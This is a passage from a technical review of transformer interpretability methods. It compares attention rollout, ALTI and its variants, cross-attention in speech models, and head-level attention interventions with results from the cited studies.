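Rollout doesn't use value vectors, output matrices, normalization steps or feed-forward blocks. For the same attention weights, it therefore gives a sink token with a near-zero value vector the same score as a word with a large one. Its entries are never negative, so contributions can't cancel. Its scores are also the same whichever token the model produces next, because the calculation doesn't use the output probabilities.

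Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) cites earlier work reporting that the residual connection in BERT has much more influence than the attention heads. If so, rollout mixes tokens faster than the model does.

The effect of the equal split builds up with depth. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, expand the product into separate terms according to how many attention steps a route from input to output contains. With the halving included, rollout becomes:

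$$R = \frac{1}{2^L}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\binom{L}{k}\,\bar{A}^{(k)}$$

Here Ā⁽ᵏ⁾ is the average over all routes that pass through attention in k layers and take the residual connection in the others. The k = 1 term is the plain mean over layers. In the two-token example, its coefficient is one half and it contributes 0.20 of the 0.37. The route through both attention layers contributes the other 0.17. In a 32-layer model, the plain mean's coefficient is less than one in a hundred million, and a typical route has 16 attention steps. The average from the second section and rollout are therefore almost unrelated in large models, though they use the same weights.

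### Why rollout favours the first token

Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders and warned that in a decoder both of their methods would be biased towards early tokens. The two-token example shows why. The second token loses some of its share to the first at every layer, while the first loses nothing. If the second token's attention weight on the first is 0.2 in each of 32 layers, its own share falls to 0.9 to the power of 32, or about 3%, and rollout attributes the other 97% to the first token. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves more generally that, with a causal mask, the context of every token converges exponentially towards the first token as layers are added, regardless of meaning.

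Attention sinks make this worse, since heads in many models give the first token far more than 0.2. Liang and colleagues computed rollout for Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B and got almost the same map for different texts, with nearly all of the score on a few unimportant tokens such as Llama's beginning-of-text marker. They then trained an image classifier on maps from several models to identify the text each map came from, and tested it on a model it had not seen. When the unseen model was Qwen2-1.5B, the classifier identified the text from 27.9% of rollout maps, 52.6% of plain layer means and 76.5% of maps for routes with exactly three attention steps. This test measures how distinctive the maps are and how well they agree across models, not how faithful they are, but a map that barely depends on the text can't be a good guide to what the model used from it.

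A related problem affects models without a causal mask. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured how much the rows of a rollout matrix differ, using the Dobrushin coefficient:

$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

A value of 0 means all rows are identical, so every position has the same scores. The coefficient is 0.63 after two layers in the two-token example and about 0.03 in the 32-layer version. Biccari and colleagues trained transformers to predict people's age from blood chemistry and other measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient fell with depth in these models too. They note that multiplying matrices of this type can produce such a pattern, so it is not in itself evidence of learning. When the rows converge, rollout can no longer show that one word of an answer depended on one passage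 and the next word on another.

They also compared rollout's ranking of the measurements with one from an approximation of SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. The two rankings agreed on some of the top measurements, but only weakly over the whole list. The paper presents rollout as a description of how attention spreads and warns against using it to explain the prediction.

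Direct tests on generative models support the same conclusion. *AtMan* compares rollout with its own method, which changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan. Rollout also did worse than average attention in the ContextCite experiments. For decoder-only models, there seems to be little reason to prefer rollout to the plain average, although rollout has a better theoretical basis.

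### ALTI: replacing the weights before multiplying

Multiplying matrices through the layers may still be sound if they contain something better than attention weights. ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in the 2022 paper cited above, takes this approach.

ALTI starts from the fact that the vector leaving an attention block, y_i, is a sum of one vector T_i(x_j) for each position j, plus constants. The vector for position j includes the attention weights, the value and output matrices of all heads, and the normalization step. For position i itself, it also includes the residual connection, so no one has to assume a share of one half. The contribution of position j depends on how close its vector comes to the total:

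$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)}$$

The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose three positions supply the vectors (4, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (4, 2). The total has a length of 6, and the three vectors lie at distances of 1, 4 and 7 from it. Subtracting each distance from 6 gives 5, 2 and −1, and the formula sets the last to zero. Dividing by the sum, 7, gives contributions of 0.71, 0.29 and 0. A norm-based score would have been positive for the third position, even though its vector points away from the result. ALTI then multiplies the contribution matrices of all layers, as rollout does with attention.

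To compare methods, Ferrando and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens from inputs to BERT classifiers and measured the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop means that the method found tokens that mattered more:

| Dataset | Rollout | Integrated gradients | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.074 | 0.223 | 0.317 |
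| IMDB (longer film reviews) | 0.090 | 0.214 | 0.308 |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 0.076 | 0.111 | 0.255 |
| Verb agreement | 0.108 | 0.315 | 0.372 |

Integrated gradients, which average a model's gradients over many steps between a blank input and the real one, were the best of the gradient methods overall, but ALTI beat them on every dataset. Plain rollout did worst. ALTI also gave more consistent scores across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

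Most of the improvement over rollout comes from how ALTI measures contributions. When multiplied through the layers in the same way, norms of the transformed vectors scored 0.134 on SST-2, and a version of ALTI that used Euclidean distance scored 0.300. So multiplying through the layers can work well, at least in encoders of this size, when the matrix entries reflect what the heads move.

ALTI keeps some of rollout's limitations. It leaves out the feed-forward blocks and does not account for which class the model predicts. It also sets negative contributions to zero, which hides any token that counted against the result, much as Voita and colleagues' relevance shares do. It keeps the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run, although deleting a token can change where the heads attend.

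Value zeroing, which came up in the experiments with student translation models, avoids some of these assumptions by intervening on the model. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* as a mixing score that covers the whole encoder layer, including the feed-forward block. They argue that attention weights, even transformed ones, describe only one part of the layer, and that the other parts can considerably change how much information the output mixes.

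### ALTI+: dividing a prediction between source and prefix

In an encoder-decoder model, rollout and ALTI stop at the cross-attention, where information from the source meets information from the target prefix. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) extends ALTI to cover both. Cross-attention weights cover only the source, but the extended method, ALTI+, applies the contribution formula to the source vectors and the residual vector together. It therefore also assigns a contribution to the prefix, which arrives through the residual connection.

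The method then traces both shares back to the input. It divides the residual's share among the prefix positions according to the decoder's self-attention contributions, and it passes the source's share through the contribution matrix of the encoder. The prefix positions may already contain source information from lower decoder layers, which also has to count as source:

$$R^{(\ell)}_{\text{source}} = C^{(\ell)}_{\text{prefix}}\,R^{(\ell-1)}_{\text{source}} + C^{(\ell)}_{\text{source}}\,C_{\text{encoder}}$$

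For example, if a layer takes 30% from the source and 70% from prefix positions that are themselves 20% source, the source's total share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%.

The method showed much less mixing in the encoders of two translation models than Brunner and colleagues had found in BERT. The token originally at a position still contributed 41% to the final vector there in a six-layer German-English model, and more than 47% in M2M, a 12-layer model that translates between 100 languages. Both the models and the measures differ between the two studies. Brunner and colleagues measured sensitivity to tiny changes, while this method uses the size and direction of vectors, so neither percentage can be taken as the true amount of mixing.

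In the German-English model, the alignment error rate was 47.7% for raw attention and 38.8% for ALTI+'s contributions. As with norms, most of this improvement may come from assigning almost no contribution to the final tokens, since just ignoring those tokens lowered the rate to 39.3%.

The shares are more useful for measuring how much the source mattered at all, which attention can't do. Across 1,000 sentences, the attention that a decoder position gave to the end token correlated strongly with the residual's share in almost every layer. This adds to the evidence that attending to the end token is a way of skipping the source, which had come mainly from one sentence. The correlation is partly built in, since attention to a nearly empty vector leaves less for the rest of the source. It confirms that this attention reduces the source's contribution, but it doesn't show that the model uses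 it when the prefix is enough.

Ferrando and colleagues also provoked hallucinations by inserting an "unknown" token into the prefix. When this turned a reasonable translation into one that shared almost nothing with the reference, the source's share dropped sharply. M2M's source share was also lower when it translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, for which it had less training data, than in the opposite direction. The researchers suspect that a prefix in such a language acts like a disturbed one, but say that this needs further research.

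### ALTI-Logit: adding the predicted word

Neither ALTI nor ALTI+ takes account of which word the model is predicting. ALTI-Logit adds this information. Ferrando and colleagues introduced it in their 2023 paper on how transformers use context, and it combines the logit contributions from the previous section with ALTI's estimate of mixing. If φ is the amount that position j adds to the logit of a word in layer ℓ, and M contains the share of each input token s in the vectors that enter that layer, the score of s is:

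$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} \phi^{(\ell)}_j\, M^{(\ell-1)}_{j,s}$$

In the paper's example, the second position adds 10 to the logit of "time" and the third adds 4. The token "upon" makes up half of the second position's vector and a quarter of the third's, so its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼, or 6. A token can have a negative score if it made the word less likely.

The researchers also tested a version without M that treats every position as if it still contained only its own token. On most of their grammar tests with GPT-2 and similar models, the two versions agreed with the grammatical evidence about equally well. Correcting for mixing helped mainly when the decisive word was far from the prediction, as when a verb is separated from its subject. As a test of faithfulness, this comparison has the weakness discussed in the first section, but it suggests that ignoring context mixing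 often does little harm in short sentences.

They also extracted word alignments from two translation models, taking the best layer for each method. The error rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | German-English model | M2M |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 48.6 | 96.4 |
| Vector norms | 41.4 | not tested |
| Distance to the output, as in ALTI+ | 38.8 | 36.4 |
| Logit contributions | 26.0 | 27.3 |

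An error rate of 96.4% means that the highest attention weight in M2M almost never fell on the corresponding word. This would happen if nearly every word attended most to the same uninformative token, as in the mBART maps described earlier, but the paper does not examine the cause. The information that M2M's decoder needs for translation is in the smaller weights and the value vectors, since the same heads give an error rate of 36.4% once those vectors are included.

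The alignment scores in the last row don't include M, so the treatment of mixing doesn't explain the result. The scores measure what each encoder output adds to the logit of the reference word and assign that amount to the word at the output's position. The improvement from 38.8% to 26.0% therefore comes from using the direction of the output and from measuring its effect on a particular word. Raw attention can't measure that effect, because it is the same for every word the decoder might choose next. The statistical program GIZA++ still had a lower error rate, 21.0%, on the same test sentences.

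### Cross-attention in speech models

Raw attention is hard to interpret in speech recognition. The encoder mixes information from across the recording before the decoder attends to it, and the input positions don't correspond to words. Developers still use cross-attention to work out when each word was spoken and to decide when a live translation system has received enough audio to continue.

In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested this use of the weights on three models. The base model has 125 million parameters, transcribes English and was trained on about 3,000 hours of speech. The small and large models have 474 and 878 million parameters, transcribe and translate English and Italian, and were trained on more than 150,000 hours. All three have encoders that combine self-attention with convolution, which directly blends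 neighbouring moments of audio. The test set was about nine hours of recordings from the European Parliament.

The researchers compared attention with saliency maps from SPES. This method divides a spectrogram (a picture of the sound's energy by time and frequency) into clusters, sets a random half of them to zero, and measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token shift. They repeated this 20,000 times to get a score for every point in the spectrogram and every output token. Cross-attention has no frequency axis and covers time in steps of 40 milliseconds, so they reduced each saliency map to the highest score at any frequency in each step. They then computed the Pearson correlation between these scores and the attention weights.

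For the base model, which has six decoder layers of eight heads, the correlations were:

| Attention weights used | Correlation with saliency |
|---|---|
| Single heads | −0.02 to 0.52 |
| Layer 1, averaged over heads | 0.111 |
| Layer 3, averaged over heads | 0.443 |
| Layer 5, averaged over heads | 0.578 |
| Layer 6, averaged over heads | 0.588 |
| All heads and layers | 0.577 |

Averaging over heads helped in every layer except the third, where one head did slightly better alone. In layer 6, single heads scored between 0.32 and 0.52, but their averaged attention scored 0.588. Each head probably has quirks that the others don't share, and averaging partly cancels them. Averaging over layers made little further difference, and the larger models showed the same pattern. The plain average did badly on Phi-3-mini but is close to the best choice here. Papi and colleagues recommend averaging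 over heads and layers for tasks such as estimating timestamps, where developers have often relied on a single layer or head.

The average correlations for the small and large models were highest for English transcription (0.633 and 0.621) and lowest for translation from Italian to English (0.485 and 0.492).

### How much of the gap is due to mixing

To separate the decoder's use of attention from the mixing in the encoder, the researchers made a second set of maps. This time they set random encoder outputs to zero, again 20,000 times. Attention reads directly from these outputs, so mixing inside the encoder can't blur the comparison. The correlations for the average over all heads and layers rose:

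| Model and task | Recording | Encoder outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Base, English transcription | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| Small, English transcription | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| Small, English to Italian | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| Small, Italian transcription | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| Small, Italian to English | 0.485 | 0.519 |

Papi and colleagues attribute the difference to context mixing, which is a likely cause. But the first set of maps also required clustering and a reduction from two dimensions to one, while the second required neither. Some of the difference may come from the detail lost in those steps.

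The second column is more informative because it excludes the encoder, and attention still often disagrees with the effect of removal. The value vectors are an obvious possible cause, since the study used raw attention weights throughout, which ignore them. ALTI+ would have corrected for the value vectors and traced the result back through the encoder's self-attention, though it would have to be extended to handle the convolutions.

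### What "half" means

The abstract says that cross-attention captures "about 50%" of the input relevance and, at best, 52–75% of the relevance for the encoder's outputs. These percentages are correlations, not shares. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.63 for the recording and from 0.52 to 0.75 for the encoder outputs. The usual way to turn a correlation into a share is to square it, which gives the proportion of the variance in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.5 therefore corresponds to 25%. On that basis, attention accounts for 24–40% of the variance in saliency for the recording and 27–56% for the encoder outputs.

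With a correlation of 0.5, if a moment's attention is two standard deviations above average, the best linear guess is that its saliency is one standard deviation above. The correlations describe only how well the two methods agree about which moments mattered relative to others, and none of them is a share of what the model relied on. The researchers rescaled the saliency scores for each output token because the totals varied widely, which removed the difference between a word that depended heavily on the recording and one that followed from the words before it.

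The "about 50%" figure also depends partly on how one compresses the saliency map. In a preliminary test with the base model, averaging over frequencies and time instead of taking the maximum lowered the correlation from 0.572 to 0.459, with the same attention weights. Papi and colleagues had a good reason to prefer the maximum, because speech concentrates its energy in narrow bands and averaging dilutes them.

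They also ran a test that doesn't require a correlation. They removed the highest-scoring parts of the recording in steps of 5% and measured how quickly the base model's transcription deteriorated, on a scale where higher is better and 100 is the maximum. Attention scored 41.2, the compressed saliency map 52.9 and the full map 91.3. Attention is therefore 11.7 points worse than saliency at the same level of detail. The 38.4-point gap between the two saliency maps comes from discarding the frequencies, which no score with one number per moment can represent. Frequencies don't matter for finding out when a word was spoken, so the 11.7-point gap is the relevant one for that purpose.

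The saliency maps are themselves estimates. Papi and colleagues call them a "silver reference" because nobody knows the true importance of each moment, and they defend using them by citing removal scores above 90 for transcription. But those scores are for the full maps, while the correlations use the compressed ones, which scored 52.9. Random error in the maps lowers any correlation with them. If 80% of the variance in the maps were real and the rest noise, a true correlation of 0.65 would appear as 0.58.

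With 20,000 repetitions, random error is probably small. Systematic error is harder to rule out because SPES runs the model on recordings with about half of the spectrogram missing, and the model may depend on different cues in these than in complete recordings. The maps also took about 27 hours to compute for the base model, while transcribing the same recordings and extracting the attention weights took two and a half minutes.

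## Changing the attention to see whether attended tokens are used

The experiments on speech models changed the recording and checked whether attention had predicted the effect. Other experiments keep the input fixed and change the attention weights. If a model uses a token because a head attends to it, removing that attention should change the output. Moradi and colleagues ran such a test on a translation model, taking part of their method from a 2019–2020 dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. That dispute mostly concerned recurrent text classifiers with a single attention layer, which transformers have since largely replaced, so some of its arguments don't carry over to a model with hundreds of heads.

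### Do other weights give the same prediction?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text in both directions. One attention layer combined the word vectors into a single vector, and a final layer used that vector to make the prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews and medical records and answering questions about news articles. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

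To check the agreement, they deleted each word in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. They also computed gradients for each word, holding the attention weights fixed. They then compared these rankings with the ranking by attention, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated:

| Dataset | Deletion, recurrent network | Gradients, recurrent network | Gradients, no mixing between words |
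|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anemia (medical records) | 0.42–0.44 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 20 Newsgroups (two sports) | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |

A τ of 0.3 means that attention and deletion rank about 65% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its τ values are much higher, which suggests that the recurrent network's mixing of information across words causes much of the disagreement, as context mixing does in a transformer. Long texts also lower τ because they contain many unimportant words whose order is mostly noise. But noise can't explain all of the disagreement, because on nearly all the datasets deletion and gradients agreed considerably better with each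 other than either did with attention.

In the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights 100 times per text. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for questions). In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste". With nearly all the attention on "was" instead, its output was still 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. In most datasets, the search found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction for a large share of texts. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few specific words decide those cases.

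The comparison with deletion carries over to transformers, and the previous section's tests of rollout and of speech models are versions of it. The search for alternative attention weights carries over less well. An output that can only be positive or negative is hard to change, but when Moradi and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of a translation model, which chooses from a whole vocabulary, only 6% of content words stayed the same. Alternative weights for a single transformer head are easy to find, but this is because the other heads and the residual connection may preserve the prediction whatever that head does.

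### Zeroing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights reflect the importance of the vectors that the attention layer reads, whatever words those vectors represent by that point. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and compared the effect with that of removing a random item in the same way. Without the rescaling, the combined vector would have been shorter than any the classifier was trained on.

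Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a randomly chosen one. But in 84 to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though these models typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences in a document may each be enough to identify its topic.

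They then ranked the attention weights and removed them from the top down until the prediction changed. Ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight often took fewer removals than ranking by the weights themselves. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking. In models without such mixing, the attention ranking did as well or better.

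Zeroing an attention weight removes much less information in a transformer than in these classifiers. The classifiers had to pass all information through the final attention layer, but a transformer has hundreds of other heads that can still read from the same position. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-headed attention and self-attention might behave differently. They also noted that checking whether the decision changes is too coarse a measure for language models, where almost any change might alter the chosen word.

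### Could a trained model produce the alternative?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients and deletion convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the weights from the part of the network that computes them, and had chosen new ones separately for each text. Nothing showed that any model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair alternative has to come from a trained model that attends differently across the whole dataset. They therefore trained a second model a to imitate the predictions of the original model b while attending elsewhere:

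$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the two models' predictions, and the second rewards a difference between their attention weights α. A larger λ pushes the weights further apart.

Such models exist. On IMDB, one had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, even though the average divergence between their attention weights was 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used each model's weights in a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. This network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. Results were similar on two other datasets, but on the fourth, about anemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention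 captures something meaningful about which words matter.

The simple network shows whether the weights pick out informative words, not whether the model used them. The second model may have copied information from "waste" to the position of "was" and then read it there. Its weights would accurately describe where it read, but they would be useless to a network that sees each word alone. The existence of a second model also does not prove that the first model's weights misrepresent the first model. If reliance means the effect of removal, the most relevant evidence in the dispute is the deletion test, which Wiegreffe and Pinter did not contest. In models that mix information across words, its results counted against attention as a measure of reliance.

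"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether attention weights mattered by making them all equal and retraining the model. On AG News, a set of news articles, the F1 score barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960, so there was no point in interpreting the weights for that task. On diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Researchers can easily apply a similar check to a transformer by making a single head's weights equal and seeing whether anything changes.

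Later, *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) tried to explain both sets of findings by asking when attention is interpretable. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants faithful importance scores would use attention instead of saliency methods, which exist for that purpose. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that need to be confirmed by ablation.

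### Setting one head's attention to a chosen value

Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, changed the attention of one transformer head at a time. They tested the effect on pronoun translation, which needs context. The English "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to (its antecedent), which is often in an earlier sentence. They gave the model translations that differed only in the pronoun and counted how often it gave the correct translation the highest probability.

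Suppose a head at position i should give a total weight of C to a set Y of n tokens, such as the pieces of the antecedent. If z is a score before the softmax, the new score for each token in Y is:

$$\tilde z_{i,j} = \log\left(\frac{C}{n\,(1-C)}\sum_{k \notin Y}\exp(z_{i,k})\right)$$

The scores of all other tokens stay the same. The formula follows from the softmax. If S is the sum of the exponentiated scores of the tokens outside Y, and every token in Y gets the same new exponentiated score E, the total weight on Y is nE / (nE + S). Setting this equal to C and solving for E gives the expression inside the logarithm.

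In the first section's example, three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 received weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the third weight to C = 0.99 requires a score of about 6.9, and the first two weights fall to 0.007 and 0.003. Lowering it to C = 0.01 requires a score of about −2.3, and the first two weights rise to 0.72 and 0.27. The first weight is always 2.7 times the second.

The intervention makes it possible to ask three separate questions about a head. Does it attend to the antecedent, judging by its average weight? Does accuracy fall when that weight is only 0.01? And does accuracy rise when the weight is 0.99? The answers sort the heads into six groups:

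| Group | Attends | At C = 0.01 | At C = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | no | no change | no change |
| Attending and fully responsive | yes | accuracy falls | accuracy rises |
| Attending and negatively responsive | yes | accuracy falls | no rise |
| Attending and positively responsive | yes | no fall | accuracy rises |
| Attending and non-responsive | yes | no change | no change |
| Non-attending and positively responsive | no | little to cut | accuracy rises |

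Only the test at 0.01 concerns reliance. A rise in performance at 0.99 shows that the model would do better if the head attended more to the antecedent, which can be true even if the model doesn't use the head now. Mąka and colleagues disregard falls in performance at 0.99, since they may only result from taking attention away from other tokens that mattered. In the example, the first position's weight dropped from 0.67 to 0.007.

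### Pronouns in two translation models

Mąka and colleagues tested two encoder-decoder models, which they fine-tuned to accept earlier sentences as context. OPUS-MT translates English to German and has six layers of eight heads in both its encoder and its decoder. The other model, a small version of the multilingual NLLB-200, has 12 layers of 16 heads in each. The German test set contains 12,000 examples and the French one 14,000.

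Most heads gave the relevant words little attention, and many that did attend to them had no effect on accuracy. Six cross-attention heads in OPUS-MT attended strongly to the English pronoun while the decoder was choosing the German one, but only two affected accuracy. In NLLB-200, several encoder heads linked the English pronoun to its antecedent during translation into French, but neither change to these heads had an effect. Other heads barely attended to the antecedent but raised accuracy by two or three points when forced to attend to it.

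The most responsive head was the fourth in the last layer of the OPUS-MT decoder. When the model chooses a pronoun, this head attends to the position where the model had earlier predicted the antecedent in German. The model relied heavily on that attention, since reducing it to 0.01 lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. Increasing it to 0.99 raised accuracy by more than 5 points.

The researchers then trained this head to attend more strongly by itself, adjusting only the parameters that produce its queries and keys. The accuracy figures, in per cent, were:

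| Version of OPUS-MT | Original | Attention forced to 0.99 | After training the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 81.46 | 87.17 | 86.42 |
| One earlier sentence as context | 78.35 | 83.53 | 82.08 |
| Three earlier sentences as context | 79.08 | 86.28 | 82.04 |

Training produced a gain of up to 5 points and changed BLEU on a separate test set by no more than 0.1. The single-sentence version was tested only where the antecedent was in the same sentence. This experiment addresses Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection because the trained head computes the new weights itself. However, forcing a weight can exaggerate the achievable gain. With three sentences of context, training produced less than half the gain from forcing.

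In all of these tests, the researchers supplied a correct translation of the earlier sentences. In normal use, the model would depend on its own translation, which may contain mistakes.

### Screening thousands of heads with gradients

Testing every head takes a lot of compute. The language model EuroLLM 9B has 1,344 heads, and with ten possible links between words to test for each, a single dataset requires 13,440 runs. The same team's *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, from September 2026, uses gradients to decide which heads are worth testing. It begins with a loss that is positive only when the model prefers a wrong word w to the correct word c:

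$$\mathcal{L} = \max\Big(0,\ \max_i p(w_i) - p(c)\Big)$$

A backward pass then estimates how much this loss would fall if a head attended more to a word. The researchers averaged these estimates over the dataset, chose the top 3% of head-link combinations, and set only those weights to 0.99. This cut computation from 5,824 GPU hours to 175 for EuroLLM 9B on the German pronoun test, and by more than 96% across the study. The researchers still had to change the weights because gradients for single examples were unreliable and could change sign as the weight increased.

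The method let the team cover 50 scenarios with four models (two sizes of EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B) translating English into German, French, Polish and Russian. Besides pronouns, the scenarios included formal and informal address, noun endings, and sentences such as "She did", where another language may need the missing verb. Some heads improved accuracy for several of these languages and problems. The results for address and noun endings were not statistically significant.

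The attention a head gave to a relevant word barely predicted how accuracy would change at 0.99. In EuroLLM 1.7B, the correlation was 0.05. Among the combinations that improved accuracy, it was 0.16 for attention and 0.70 for gradients.

One would expect a weak correlation here even if attention tracked reliance perfectly, but the team reads it as a dissociation between attention and performance. Raising a head's weight on the antecedent from 0.9 to 0.99 would help little, while raising it in a head that had ignored the antecedent may help a lot. Testing whether the model uses its existing attention to the antecedent requires reducing that attention, which *Scaling Attention Head Analysis* reports doing for only a few heads.

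### High attention, no effect

Two of those heads are in EuroLLM 1.7B. Head 9 in layer 14 attends strongly to the English pronoun when the model is about to write its translation. Head 9 in layer 24 attends to the earlier verb when the model has to supply a missing verb. Setting either head's attention weight on these words to 0.99 did not improve accuracy. One possible reason was that the heads already attended to them as much as was useful. If so, accuracy should level off at weights above the usual one and drop at weights below it.

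The researchers set the weights to 11 values from 0.01 to 0.99, and accuracy did not change significantly in either direction. They conclude that these heads are not crucial for choosing the right word. They hypothesize that the model has redundant heads, such as head 9 in layer 15, which attends to the position right after the one that head 9 in layer 14 attends to.

The conclusion about single heads is sound for effects large enough for the test to detect. The 99% confidence interval for the unmodified model was about ±0.8 points for German pronouns and ±1.5 points for German verbs, so smaller effects could have gone unnoticed. Comparing the model's answers on each sentence before and after the change would have been more sensitive, since the test sentences were the same.

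Besides redundancy, another explanation of the null result is that the head matters for something the test doesn't measure. The German versions all contain a pronoun in the same place and differ only in which pronoun it is. A head that reads the English "it" may help the model recognize that a pronoun comes next, which would raise the probability of all the versions. Mąka and colleagues suggested in 2024 that unresponsive heads might serve other tasks. A third explanation is that the head adds almost nothing, because the value vector at the attended position is short or points in an irrelevant direction, in which case the attention weight really would be misleading.

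To tell these apart, one could reduce attention at once in both heads suspected of being redundant. Suppose the right pronoun leads by 4 logits, and two heads that read the antecedent each contribute 3. Removing either head alone leaves a lead of 1, so accuracy doesn't change, but removing both puts the wrong pronoun ahead by 2. Testing one head at a time would therefore miss their combined effect on the answer. The 2026 study did not run the joint test, so redundancy remains a plausible guess.

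The 2024 study did change heads in pairs, but it raised their attention to 0.99 instead of lowering it. It then compared the gain from raising both heads together with the sum of their separate gains. If one head adds 3 points, the other adds 2, and both together add 4, the overlap is 1 out of 5, or 20%. The overlap was usually below 20% for German and between 15 and 26% for French, and Mąka and colleagues concluded that redundancy was limited.

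This doesn't necessarily contradict the later hypothesis, though it seems to. The pairs consisted of the heads with the largest gains, whereas the 2026 question is about heads with no gain. Heads can also replace each other when one fails and still add to each other's effect when both attend more strongly. In the example with a lead of 4 logits, each head can substitute for the other even though their contributions simply add.

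### When the rest of the model compensates

Redundancy among heads can also appear only after an intervention. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious cause.

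Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such compensation for single heads. They replaced a head's output with its output on an unrelated text and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. They compared this with the change in the head's direct effect, which is its own term in the sum that makes up the logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

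If a head contributes 0.5 directly but the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found this effect for many heads in the later layers of several model families, using ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, it occurred even for heads in the last layer, which no attention or feed-forward block follows. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, then:

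$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing the head scales the remaining 9.5 up by a ratio of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

Other heads can also change where they attend. For example, the sentence "Anna and Paul came home, and Paul handed a drink to" should continue with "Anna". *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when the three heads that normally copy the name in this kind of task are ablated, backup heads attend more to the name and copy it, while heads that normally suppress the name attend to it less. An attention map from the intact model can't show this, because the backup heads change their attention only when the main ones fail.

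Self-repair is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda found that compensation varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. On average, though, ablating a compensated head still caused a small but noticeable drop. Ablating a head that contributes strongly should therefore often change a sensitive measure such as the logit, even if accuracy doesn't change.

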